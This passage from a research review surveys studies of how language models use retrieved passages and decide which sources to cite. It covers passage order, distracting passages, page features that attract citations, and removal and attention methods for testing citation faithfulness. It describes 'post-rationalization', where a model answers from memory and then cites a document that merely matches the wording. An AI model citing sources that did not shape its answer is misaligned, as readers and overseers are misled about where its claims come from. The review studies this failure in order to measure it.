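Cuconasu and colleagues then gave the models the top five passages found by a retriever and reranker, in five different orders. One followed the ranking, one reversed it and one was random. The fourth put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model had made best use of a relevant passage, and the fifth put them where misleading passages had done the least harm. None of the carefully chosen orders differed significantly from random order. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% in all five, and Qwen 2.5 7B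 between 68.5% and 71.7%. Other retrieval methods gave the same result.

The proposed explanation is that the top of a real ranking contains both useful and misleading passages. With the retrievers that compare vectors, more than 60% of questions had at least one highly misleading passage among the top ten. Qwen 2.5 7B made the best use of passages in last place and the next best in first place, so an order designed to help it puts the top-ranked passage last and the second-ranked passage first. If the top-ranked passage is right and the second is misleading, both get a favoured place, and the harm from the misleading passage offsets the benefit from the right one. The ranking can't prevent this because it measures only how relevant passages appear, and both appear relevant.

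The experiment doesn't test this explanation against others. When several of the five passages contain the answer, at least one will usually be in a good position regardless of order, so position would matter less even if no passage were misleading. A five-passage prompt also has a shorter middle for the model to neglect than a 20-passage one, although Cuconasu and colleagues also ran the test with ten. Finally, the average can stay the same if shuffling the passages corrects some answers and spoils others.

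Studies disagree about whether passage order matters with real search results. *ReFilter* (2026), which describes a method for weighting retrieved text, reports that shuffling the passages reduced the accuracy of standard RAG more than that of its own system. The comparison by Cuconasu and colleagues is more informative about ranking strategies because it covers several deliberate orders as well as a random one. It gives developers little reason to expect much improvement from rearranging a short list of passages.

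### Why misleading passages rank highly

The measure of how misleading a passage is comes from Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*. They put a single irrelevant passage in the prompt with a question, and instructed the model to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if it didn't contain the answer. The score is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

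$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

where q is the question and p is the passage. A score near 0 means that the model recognises the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means that it is almost certain to answer anyway. Cuconasu and colleagues counted passages above 0.8 as highly misleading.

Suppose the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, and a retrieved passage says that Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, was born on August 1, 1843. The passage has the right surname and a birth date, so a careless reader could mistake that date for Abraham's. A passage about the climate of Illinois would be just as irrelevant but much less likely to mislead.

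A model could also fail to abstain because it remembers the answer from training. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since the model's memory should affect all of them similarly. Scores for the same passages were similar across models. Passages with higher scores also reduced accuracy more when they appeared next to a passage that contained the answer.

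Amiraz and colleagues collected irrelevant passages at each rank for questions from four standard collections, after removing any that stated or implied the right answer. For every retrieval method they tried, the average distraction score was highest at the top of the ranking and fell further down. Adding a reranker raised this score further in the top five places. A reranker is better at removing passages that are obviously off topic, so the irrelevant passages that remain tend to be those that most resemble an answer.

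The model had only one passage each time, so this effect comes from which passage the ranking selected, not from its position in the prompt. If a developer moved a wrong passage that ranks first to the middle of the prompt, it would still be misleading, though perhaps a little less so.

In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, stronger retrieval methods found more useful passages, but the irrelevant passages they returned were also more misleading. Better search still improved accuracy overall. With the passages in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly using keyword search alone and 68.5% using a vector retriever with a reranker.

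### Ranking first or merely being retrieved

A study of Polish law suggests that getting the right text into the prompt can matter much more than ranking it first. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (Cengiz, 2026) tested retrieval systems on 300 multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams for legal traineeships. The official answer key names the provision behind each answer, usually just one, and the systems had to find it among 82,508 articles of law. A small Gemini model then received up to ten articles, chose an answer and named the provision that supported it.

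Answer accuracy was a weak measure of retrieval, because the model got 92.7% of the questions right without any documents. Naming the provision was harder. The table's two retrieval columns cover the 264 questions whose provision was in the collection, and the last column covers all 300.

| What the model received | Right provision ranked first | Right provision in top ten | Model named it |
|---|---|---|---|
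| Articles from a system with a reranker | 72.3% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| Articles from the same system without the reranker | 44.7% | 68.6% | 56.7% |
| Articles from a simpler system that merges three searches | 51.9% | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| Articles including the right provision, added by hand | 100% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Random articles from the right statute | 0.4% | 8.0% | 37.7% |
| No articles | – | – | 47.0% |

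The system with the reranker ranked the right provision first about 20 points more often than the simpler system did, but the model named the provision slightly less often with the reranker, a difference small enough to be chance. The two systems had the provision in the top ten about equally often, and both did much better than no retrieval. Cengiz concludes that getting a provision into the prompt affects how often the model names it, but that moving it from rank five to rank one makes no difference.

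The comparison is indirect, because Cengiz compared whole retrieval systems and didn't move a provision while keeping the other articles the same. Some of the results also suggest that the answer depends on more than whether the right provision was retrieved. Keyword search had it in the top ten for 76.1% of questions and an earlier version of the reranking system for 77.3%, but the model named the provision 66.0% of the time with keyword search and 61.3% with the reranking system. This difference could be due to chance or to the prompt's length limit, which sometimes cut articles short. The reranker may also have surrounded the right provision with more convincing wrong ones, as the findings of Amiraz and colleagues would predict.

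Adding random articles from the right statute reduced the share of provisions that the model named from 47.0%, with no articles, to 37.7%. The plausible but wrong text apparently kept the model from using what it had learned in training. These results come from one small model and from exam questions that always name the statute and often repeat its wording. A lawyer's own questions would probably be harder to match to the right article.

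### Admission, content and order

Of the three ways a passage can influence the answer, being included in the prompt has the clearest support in the Polish study. But inclusion helps less as the list grows. When Liu and colleagues gave models real search results instead of arranged ones, increasing the number from 20 to 50 improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. The retriever was still finding more answers, but the models made little use of them.

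The clearest evidence that a passage's content affects the answer comes from Cuconasu and colleagues, who replaced a harmless passage with a misleading one and kept the number of passages the same. This effect is connected to rank, because scores from Amiraz and colleagues show that search systems tend to give the highest ranks to the passages most able to mislead.

The effect of passage order ranges from about 2 points for GPT-5.2 to more than 20 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and some models that answer questions about images. With passages from a real search, Cuconasu and colleagues could not detect an effect of order on average accuracy. When a top-ranked source determines a large recent model's answer from text, its inclusion in the prompt and its content are therefore more likely causes than its early position. Order may still affect which source the model cites, even when the answer stays the same.

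## What makes a model cite one source rather than another

Researchers can't separate the effects of source order and content on citation using records of ordinary use, so several groups have given models fixed sets of sources and varied their order or content.

### Two sources that differ in one way

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six language models two sources for each product question and recorded which one the answer linked to first. All three researchers work for Sprinklr, a software company that has piloted a tool, based on their results, for winning citations.

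GPT-4o replaced the names of brands, products and publishers in 100 product reviews with invented ones, so that a model couldn't favour a name it knew from training. It then wrote pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 factors, such as whether the text stated a price or how confident it sounded. The two versions otherwise gave the same facts at almost the same length. For each of 17 factors, each model received 80 pairs with three wordings of the question, in both orders, and repeated every combination five times, for 2,400 trials. The other factor was position in the list, which needed only 1,200 trials because the order was itself the difference being tested. The six models completed 252,000 trials in total. About 86% of the answers contained a single link, so the source cited first was usually the only one cited.

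The results are odds ratios. If the stronger version comes first in 80 of 100 answers and the weaker one in 20, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Dividing by the odds of an even contest, which are 1, gives a ratio of 4. A ratio below 1 means that the supposedly weaker version won more often. For some of the factors, the table gives the lowest and highest ratios among the six models, and how many times in 100 the stronger version would win at the lowest ratio.

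| Stronger version against weaker version | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Wins in 100 at the lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic against off topic | 221 | over 10,000 | over 99 |
| First in the list against second | 1,795 | over 10,000 | over 99 |
| Dated 2026 against dated 2019 | 14.4 | over 10,000 | 94 |
| Price against no price | 6.3 | over 10,000 | 86 |
| Specifications against none | 8.6 | over 10,000 | 90 |
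| Evidence for claims against none | 2.1 | over 10,000 | 68 |
| Question's key terms against none | 6.0 | 40 | 86 |
| Consistent against self-contradictory | 1.7 | 4.1 | 64 |
| Clear sections against dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 | 44 |

A ratio above 10,000 means a near-certain win. Its exact value has no meaning because, when one version wins almost every trial, ever larger ratios fit the data about equally well.

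Topic, price, date and position in the list produced statistically clear wins in all six models. Vishwakarma and colleagues describe all four as having ratios above 100, but in their results only topic and position reached that level in every model. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, a stated price won about 86 to 89 times in 100.

The results for dates suggest that models compare dates rather than simply favouring new ones. A source dated 2026 had a large advantage over one dated 2019, but a much smaller advantage over an undated source, with ratios from 1.2 to 13. An undated source had only a slight advantage over one dated 2019, with ratios from 1.3 to 2.3. If each date changed a source's appeal by a fixed amount, multiplying these two smaller ratios would give the ratio for 2026 against 2019. In every model, the measured ratio was at least nine times that product.

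Layout hardly mattered, but this kind of test could miss a weak preference. If a model always cited the first of two nearly identical texts, each layout would win half the trials, because each comes first in half of them, and the ratio would be 1. The experiment therefore shows that layout couldn't outweigh order, but layout might still have an effect where order matters less. Self-contradiction was also a surprisingly small handicap, since the version that contradicted itself still came first in roughly 20% to 36% of answers.

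### Five sources that differ in many ways

Order had a much smaller effect when the sources were ordinary web pages on different lines. *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) used 229 queries, each with five sources, and ten models from six companies. The models did no searching, and every model that answered a query received the same five sources in the same order. Bajemon and Rochet work for TW3 Partners, which sells AI visibility services under the name Citead.

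The researchers measured each source's citation share, the weighted fraction of the answer credited to it. With five sources, equal shares would be 0.2 each. The first source averaged 0.234, about 1.4 times the fifth source's 0.164. Even this gap may not come entirely from order, because the researchers didn't shuffle the sources, and the earlier ones may have been better.

Bajemon and Rochet tested what predicts citation share by ranking the five sources in each answer by share and comparing that ranking with various predictions. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Predicting that earlier sources would get larger shares gave a correlation of only 0.131. Predicting a model's ranking from the other models' average shares worked far better, with a correlation of 0.704. By comparison, moving the third of five sources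 to the top gives a ranking that has a correlation of 0.7 with the original.

Agreement among models was almost as high, at 0.689, when the comparison left out models from the same company. Some of this agreement could come from a shared preference for early sources, since all the models received the sources in the same order, but position predicts too little to explain most of it. The best automatic predictors, which used the question and the sources but not the answers, reached about 0.58. Adding position to two of the predictors changed their scores by only about 0.01, and lowered one of them. The models therefore seem to respond to much the same features of the text, including some that these predictors miss.

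*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports similar agreement among models about which scientific papers to cite. Models from different companies chose among real papers under a strict citation limit, with details such as prestige hidden. They shared one pattern of preferences, which was predictable from the papers' titles and abstracts. The same test did not detect that pattern in experts in the field.

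### When order decides

The results of the two experiments with web text seem to conflict. The order of the sources almost determined which one the model cited when there were two, but was a weak predictor when there were five. A likely explanation is that order determines the choice when sources are nearly identical, and content does when they differ. This is an inference, since neither study varied how similar the sources were.

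The same small bias could produce both results. Suppose a model in effect scores each source out of 100 and adds three points to the first. If two sources would otherwise score the same, the first always wins. If they typically differ by 20 points, the bonus changes the winner only in the few close cases. The number of links also matters, because an answer with a single link cites only the winner, while an answer with several can give a slightly weaker source nearly as much space.

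An experiment by Chen and Koudas partially tests this explanation. They took eight real sources for each of 100 questions, rotated them so that every source appeared once in each position, and collected 9,600 answers from two small models. The OpenAI model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited it in 57% to 59% of answers regardless of position. The search system's original ranking still predicted the OpenAI model's citations after the rotation, so the higher-ranked pages also had some advantage in content.

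With real and varied sources, order had a moderate effect on one model and none on the other, as the explanation predicts. The Gemini result is more striking because an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always cited the first of two nearly identical reviews. But the newer Gemini model may have less position bias, in which case the similarity of the sources would not explain the difference.

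In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent search the web to answer 129 everyday questions, and they saved every search and result. They then found 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same required fact. For each pair, they swapped the two pages' positions in the saved results, left the rest of the record unchanged and had the model write the answer again.

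In the original answers, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5, a gap of 42 points. When two pages swapped positions, moving up raised a page's chance of citation by an estimated 7.9 points in one set of pairs and 0.0 points in another. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the gap, because the swapped pages weren't always at ranks 1 and 5. But they suggest that most of the gap comes from which pages the search ranks highly rather than from the order in which they appear.

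A shared fact alone did not make order decisive. Two pages that share a fact can still differ in wording, detail and everything else they cover. The agent's answers also had room for many citations, with a median of 29 citation markers spread over six pages. Order may therefore be decisive only when the texts are almost interchangeable and the answer has room for one link. A firmer test would keep the model and prompt fixed while varying the similarity of the sources and the number of links.

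### Relevance, price and date on real pages

Chen and Koudas also collected answers from ChatGPT's model, Gemini and Perplexity daily for 90 days, from June 24 to September 21, 2026. The main collection has 143,249 answers and 396,188 citations for the 651 questions about US home internet. A second collection has 14,850 answers and 71,849 citations for 55 questions about proposal-writing software for architecture, engineering and construction firms. The researchers are academics, but they run the monitoring platform that gathered the answers, and they wrote the questions for organisations that use it.

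Popular websites attract citations for many reasons, so pages were compared with others on the same website. In the home internet data, pages had 15.5% more citations when their best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation more closely, and 14.1% more when their title did. In the software data, the figures were 12.9% and 26.4%. Following popular advice on page design was much less closely associated with citations. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations in comparisons across websites, but 3.4% fewer within the same website, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The websites that use such blocks were evidently popular for other reasons.

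Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, reached a similar result with about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Within a website, pages had about 30% more citations for each standard deviation increase in the words they shared with the questions, the strongest effect of any page feature. Question blocks had a small effect and page speed had none. Moore and Dunne work for Discovered Labs, a company that tracks AI citations for clients. Their commercial interest is less of a worry here because the finding undermines much of the advice that such companies give.

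These collections mix two steps, the search returning a page and the model citing it, because a page that matches the question is also more likely to reach the model. Chen and Koudas believe that a page's content affects citations mainly through its effect on search results. In the home internet data, how often and how highly ChatGPT's search returned a page explained 32% of the differences in citations between pages on the same website, compared with 2.8% for all the page features they measured.

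Content also affects which of the retrieved pages a model cites. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed each test page last, after five pages from a search. GPT-4.1-mini cited the unedited test page for 56.6% of the questions. This rose to 79.5% when an editing system looked for each page's weakness and changed about 5% of its text. Rewriting the whole page in simpler language gave 71.1%, while adding technical terms gave 55.8%. The edits must account for the improvement, because the page's position never changed. However, Tian and colleagues designed the editing system themselves, and in a smaller test with ChatGPT the citation rate rose only from 39% to 48%.

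A stated price and a recent date seem to matter less on real pages than in the experiment with paired reviews. Moore and Dunne found that pricing pages had about 31% more citations than comparable pages, but Chen and Koudas found no clear advantage for them, and the number of prices on a page made no difference. In the home internet data, older pages had about 5% fewer citations per standard deviation of age. In Moore and Dunne's data, older pages had slightly more citations, perhaps because new pages had less time to collect them. A missing price probably matters more when someone asks which vacuum cleaner to buy than when someone asks why a router keeps disconnecting. Real pages also rarely differ only in date.

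### Familiar names

The experiment with paired reviews used invented names, so it couldn't measure any preference for brands or websites that a model already knows. Chen and Koudas tested for such a preference by giving models a question, profiles of five products and an excerpt about each product from another publisher. The models had to choose a top three. They hid or showed the brand names and the publisher names independently, without changing the facts.

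A model's answers vary somewhat even when the same prompt is repeated. Showing brand names changed how often products reached the top three by 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for the OpenAI model, and by 3.3 times as much for Gemini. Publisher names had a smaller effect, at 1.3 times for the OpenAI model and 1.6 times for Gemini. A familiar name could hurt a product as well as help it. With the names shown, the OpenAI model placed the internet provider Spectrum in the top three 33 percentage points less often and Google Fiber 12 points more often.

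The names had an effect even when the prompt stated that they were random and carried no information. With that statement included, the same profile reached the OpenAI model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. This shows that a name can outweigh the facts beside it, but the model was recommending products, not citing sources.

The evidence on citations is less direct. Chen and Koudas asked the OpenAI model, without search, which websites it would recommend for each question. When the model later searched, its odds of citing a page from one of those websites were 1.6 times its odds of citing another page at the same rank. It also included a brand's name in its searches in 67% of cases when it had recommended the brand from memory, and in 11% when it had not. Familiarity can therefore help a page before the model has read any sources. Amani and colleagues found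 that the pages chatbots cited came from more popular websites than the search results as a whole did.

Popular websites may also have better pages, so these patterns don't prove that models prefer well-known names. Tian and colleagues expanded a university's page on its machine learning course, but a model asked for the "best online machine learning courses" still cited the teaching platform Coursera instead. They attribute this to Coursera's reputation, although Coursera is also a reasonable source for a question about online courses in general.

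A model may also favour the language it handles best. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models only relevant documents and found that the models cited English documents more reliably than those in other languages. The documents' position in the prompt strengthened this preference.

### When a second source adds nothing

A page may also go uncited because another page has already supplied the same information. If two pages give a museum's opening hours, a short answer needs only one of them. This could help explain why citation windows are so small. Small advantages, such as coming first, would also matter whenever several pages would do equally well.

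The two experiments with web text offer some support. When the sources were two versions of the same review, about 86% of answers linked to only one. Given five different pages, nine of the ten models cited about four on average. The models evidently could cite most of their sources when each contained different information, but the comparison is loose because the prompts and questions also differed.

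Retrieved sources often repeat the same fact. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 200 questions about long documents, each with 15 passages or images selected by a search. For 52% of the questions, at least two of these items each supported the same fact needed for the answer. Claude labelled the items, and two people who checked a sample found that most of its errors were missed repeats, so the true figure may be higher.

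But models don't always leave out the copies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini cited about five of the 15 items per question, while versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training for the task cited 1.5 to 2. Training therefore seems to affect how many sources a model cites, even given the same evidence.

Selvam and Ghosh found mixed evidence on whether equivalent pages simply replace each other. About three quarters of the pages they reviewed supported at least one required fact. The agent found a median of 12 pages per question and cited six, so it probably left out many usable ones. But another part of the experiment counts against replacement. For each pair of pages that supported the same fact, the researchers rewrote one page both as plain prose and with headings and lists. The structured version received an average of half a citation more per answer, and the other page in the pair lost almost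 no citations.

In one pair, both pages gave the rule that a passport must be valid for six months. The model cited the unedited page in all four versions of the answer, and also cited the edited page when that page had headings and lists. The edited page didn't displace the other, which suggests that neither made the other unnecessary. But these were long answers with many citations, so they don't show what happens when there is room for only one. Adding structure increased the number of times an answer cited the page, but its effect on whether the answer cited the page at all was too small to distinguish from chance.

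Tian and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that redundancy is not usually why a page goes uncited. They used a language model to compare each of 949 uncited pages with a page cited in an answer to the same query. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked the information the query called for, and in another 23.6% the system couldn't read the page properly. Only 5.5% of the pairs fell into the category that included redundancy, which also covered pages where the answer was in a part the system had cut off.

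The figure is low partly because of the pages in that collection. When a search returns mostly unsuitable pages, the model has few equivalent ones to choose between. Most of the pages GPT-5.4 found, by contrast, contained something useful. The procedure also assigned each page to the first problem that applied, so few pages reached the last category. A more direct test would be to remove a cited page and see whether the model then cites an equivalent page it had ignored.

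How a model treats redundant sources also depends on the developer's instructions. Leto and colleagues told their model to cite no more documents than necessary, which discourages citing sources that repeat each other. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* guide gives a sample instruction with the opposite effect: "If multiple retrieved sources materially support a proposition, cite all of them." DeepSeek's published web search prompt for R1, reproduced on NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025) page, likewise instructs the model to include every relevant citation number and discourages citing the same page repeatedly. Such a prompt could explain DeepSeek's high citation rate in the donated conversations, but so could the small number of search results that DeepSeek received per answer.

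## Whether the cited sources are the ones that shaped the answer

A model can cite a page because it is relevant, recent or early in the list, even if the page had no effect on the answer. An uncited page can also influence the answer, and one sign of this is a claim that only uncited pages support. Researchers have tested the link between citation and influence by planting phrases in documents, removing text from the prompt and tracing the computation inside the model.

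### Support and cause

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations check only for correctness.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the model receives two documents, one naming Berlin as the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. The model almost certainly learned the answer in training. If it answers from memory and then cites the first document because the document agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful. A faithful citation of the first document would look the same as an unfaithful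 one, so a reader can't tell them apart by comparing the answer with its source.

A source can also cause a statement that it doesn't support. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, about Antarctica's weather in January and provided a Wikipedia article to answer from. The article gives monthly averages at McMurdo Station that range from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January. The model gave −26 °C to −3 °C as the range for January. The article's sentence evidently caused the error, but someone looking for a source that supports the claim would find none.

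A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to confirm a fact. But tracing an error or slant to its source, or predicting how the answer would change if a page changed, requires faithful citations, which identify the sources that shaped the answer.

### Citations added to a finished answer

Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. They tested for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model received five Wikipedia passages for each question. Cohere's prompt had it judge which passages were relevant, choose which to cite, write the answer without citations, and only then write it again with them.

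The researchers took short cited phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and ran the questions again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably just matching words.

| Document with the planted phrase | Questions | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
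| Document judged relevant but not cited before | 702 | 57% |
| Document already cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The new answers repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. The 12% for random documents is 116 citations in the 936 cases where the phrase recurred.

In a test by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of planted documents attracted a citation. They conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the test didn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The random documents give the clearest result, because adding "Emperor penguin" to a passage that already discusses the size of penguins may make it look like real evidence, and citing it is then a smaller mistake. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, a 2026 reproduction of the test, also identifies a missing control. A model's citations vary between runs, so some of these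 documents might have gained a citation without the planted phrase. The experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not whether the answer itself came from memory.

Editing the retrieved passages tests more directly whether the model used them. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a procedure that finds a value, such as a date, in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it throughout the passages with a false one. If the model then gives the false date, it used the passages; if it still gives the original, it relied on memory. The procedure discards cases where the model gives neither date or both, and excludes values that appear in the question. However, a model may reject a false date that conflicts with its memory, even though it would have used the passage with the true date. The test therefore can't show which source the model uses when the two agree, only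 which prevails when they conflict.

### Measuring influence by removing text

A researcher can test a document's influence without introducing a falsehood by removing the document and checking how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. The researcher calculates this probability with and without the document, keeping the wording fixed. If the sentence was ten times as likely with the document, the document had a strong influence. If the probability hardly changes, the model didn't need the document to produce the sentence. Because the model doesn't write a new answer, random variation between runs can't distort the comparison.

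Testing every source separately requires one run per source, and it misses sources that matter only in combination. ContextCite instead removes many sources at once. It usually treats each sentence of the supplied text as a source and works as follows:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, with each sentence having a 50% chance of staying.
2. Calculate the probability of the original statement from the remaining text.
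3. Repeat this with other random selections, typically 32 in all.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present.

The linear model has the form

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here p is the probability of the original statement, v₁ is 1 if the first sentence stayed in and 0 if it didn't, w₁ is that sentence's weight, b is a constant, and d is the number of sentences. The left side is the log-odds of the statement. The method uses log-odds because, like a weighted sum, they can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A fitting technique called LASSO sets most of the weights to zero, which suits cases where only a few sentences matter.

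In the Antarctica example, ContextCite used 32 random removals to score 98 sentences. The two highest weights, 58.1 and 33.9, went to the sentences on temperatures at McMurdo Station and on the Antarctic Peninsula, and the third highest was 3.06. The method therefore identified the sentence that the model had misread.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model's statement usually depended on only a few sentences of the source text. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95% of Llama-3-8B's statements, at most six sentences were relevant in question answering and at most 11 in news summaries, even when the text had a hundred sentences or more. A small citation window may therefore partly reflect how few passages a statement depends on. But these sentences came from single articles rather than dozens of competing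 web pages, and an answer with many statements may depend on many more sentences in total.

This concentration also explains why 32 removals can be enough. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. In tests with two small models, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including removing sentences one at a time and choosing the sentences closest in meaning to the statement. The passage most similar to a claim is therefore not always the one that produced it. The weights can also help find poisoned text.

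Removing sources to test their influence can also miss some that shaped the answer. Suppose an answer gives a person's birth year as 1990 and then the person's age as 34. The age depends on the source for the birth year, but ContextCite may find no source for the age, because it leaves the earlier sentence of the answer in place when it removes sources. The method also takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. It needs the probability of a fixed text, so researchers can apply it much more easily to open models than to a commercial chatbot.

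### When two pages give the same fact

Duplicate pages can hide each other's influence from a removal test. Suppose a user asks when a museum opens, and the prompt contains pages A and B, which both say ten o'clock, and a third page about parking. The model answers "ten o'clock" with 95% probability if the prompt includes at least one of A and B, and with 5% probability if it includes neither. Removing only A or only B therefore leaves the probability at 95%, while removing both lowers it to 5%.

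Removing either A or B alone leaves the probability at 95% because the other page is still there. Therefore, a test that removes one page at a time would give both pages a score of zero, the same as the parking page, although together they determine the answer.

Random removals sometimes take out both pages, which shows their joint effect. In log-odds, 95% is 2.94 and 5% is −2.94. If every combination is equally common and we ignore the LASSO adjustment, the best-fitting linear model has a constant of −1.47 and gives A and B a weight of 2.94 each and the parking page a weight of zero.

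| Pages present | Actual probability | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 99% |
| A only | 95% | 81% |
| B only | 95% | 81% |
| Neither | 5% | 19% |

The two weights add up to 5.89, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when both pages are removed. But the additive model wrongly predicts that removing only one page would noticeably lower the log-odds, because a sum can't represent that either page alone is enough.

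The error grows with the number of copies. If five pages give the opening time, each makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in about one of every 16 random removals. Each page is then credited with a sixteenth of the joint effect, and all five together with less than a third. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions against removals that it wasn't fitted to. Yuan and colleagues found repeated facts in the search results for about half of their questions, so the problem is probably common.

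An answer about the museum might cite only A. That citation would be correct, but it would make A look essential and B irrelevant, even though the two pages had the same effect.

### How much cited pages contribute

Researchers can't run removal tests inside commercial search services, so some estimate a page's contribution from the finished answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) distinguish a page's selection as a citation from its *absorption*, which is how much of its language, evidence or structure ends up in the answer. They analysed 602 prompts sent to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google (AI Overviews and Gemini, treated as one platform), and retrieved the text of 18,151 cited pages.

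Their influence score runs from 0 to 1:

$$I = 0.20\min\left(\frac{n}{3},1\right) + 0.15(1-f) + 0.20\,c + 0.25\,t + 0.20\,\frac{g_2+g_3}{2}$$

In the formula, n is the number of times the answer refers to the page, f is how far into the answer the first reference appears, and c is the share of paragraphs that refer to the page. The other terms measure shared wording. t compares the vocabulary of the page and the answer, giving more weight to distinctive words, and g₂ and g₃ measure the overlap in two-word and three-word phrases.

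| Platform | Citations per prompt | Mean influence score | Median influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.271 | 0.261 |
| Google | 12.1 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.065 | 0.033 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, but its average page scored more than four times as high as the average page from either of the other two. Perplexity's mean is nearly twice its median, so a minority of its pages contributed much more than the rest. Encyclopedia pages averaged 0.214 and news pages 0.073, although news sites were among the most frequently cited.

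The formula suggests that the gap between platforms comes partly from how they display citations. A single reference in the answer adds 0.067 to a page's score, before any credit for shared wording. More than half of the pages from Google and Perplexity scored less than that, so the analysis evidently counted no reference to those pages in the text. The pages may have appeared only in a list of sources, or the software may have missed their citation markers. Zhang, He and Yao also mention answer length and the processing of web pages as possible explanations.

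They describe the score as an observational proxy, not a measure of causal dependence. A page that repeats what the model already knew could score highly because its wording resembles the answer. The score shows uneven use better than a citation count does but, like citation share, it can't show which page's removal would have changed the answer.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

With an open model, researchers can look for signs of influence in the computation itself. Each layer has many attention units, called heads, that run in parallel and weight the earlier tokens in different ways. According to *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous paper, earlier research found a small set of "retrieval heads" that focus on relevant passages in a long prompt. These heads help the model copy information from the prompt, and disabling them makes the model much worse at recalling facts from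 it.

Other heads serve different functions, so averaging over all of them can mislead. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. One head focused on the three distances in the match report, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Two others focused on unrelated words, and a seemingly arbitrary token had the highest average score across all heads.

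AT2 uses removal tests to learn a coefficient for each attention head, so that the weighted attention predicts the effect of removing text. Training uses 32 random removals for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of running the model once. AT2's scores predicted the effects of removals about as well as separate removal tests on each answer did. Attention can therefore indicate influence quickly, but only after calibration against removals.

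### Where the decision to cite is made

A model may use one set of signals to write the answer and another to decide whether to add a citation marker. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the decision to cite in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model questions with short factual answers, each with either a relevant document or a distractor, and told it to cite the document only if the information came from it. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was a single sentence naming Kampala.

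The researchers used activation patching. They ran the model with each document, replaced some of the internal numbers in one run with those from the other, and measured whether the model was then more likely to continue with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop. If replacing the numbers for one word restored the citation, that part of the computation affected whether the model cited the document.

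The decision to cite depended on components across several layers, not on a single head. The earliest layer processed the word "Uganda" in the document, and later layers passed this information to the same word in the question. The question's text was identical in both runs, but replacing the numbers for "Uganda" there was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Heads and other components in the middle layers then added to the signal. Disrupting one of these heads removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, whereas restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Later layers combined the signals and raised the bracket's score above the full stop's.

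Van Dort and Heuss conclude that when the model cites a document, it relies heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same entity, and less on whether the answer came from the document. The model's representation of the answer was not among the parts that most affected the citation. If asked for the capital of Uganda, the model could therefore cite a document that mentions Uganda even if it remembered Kampala from training.

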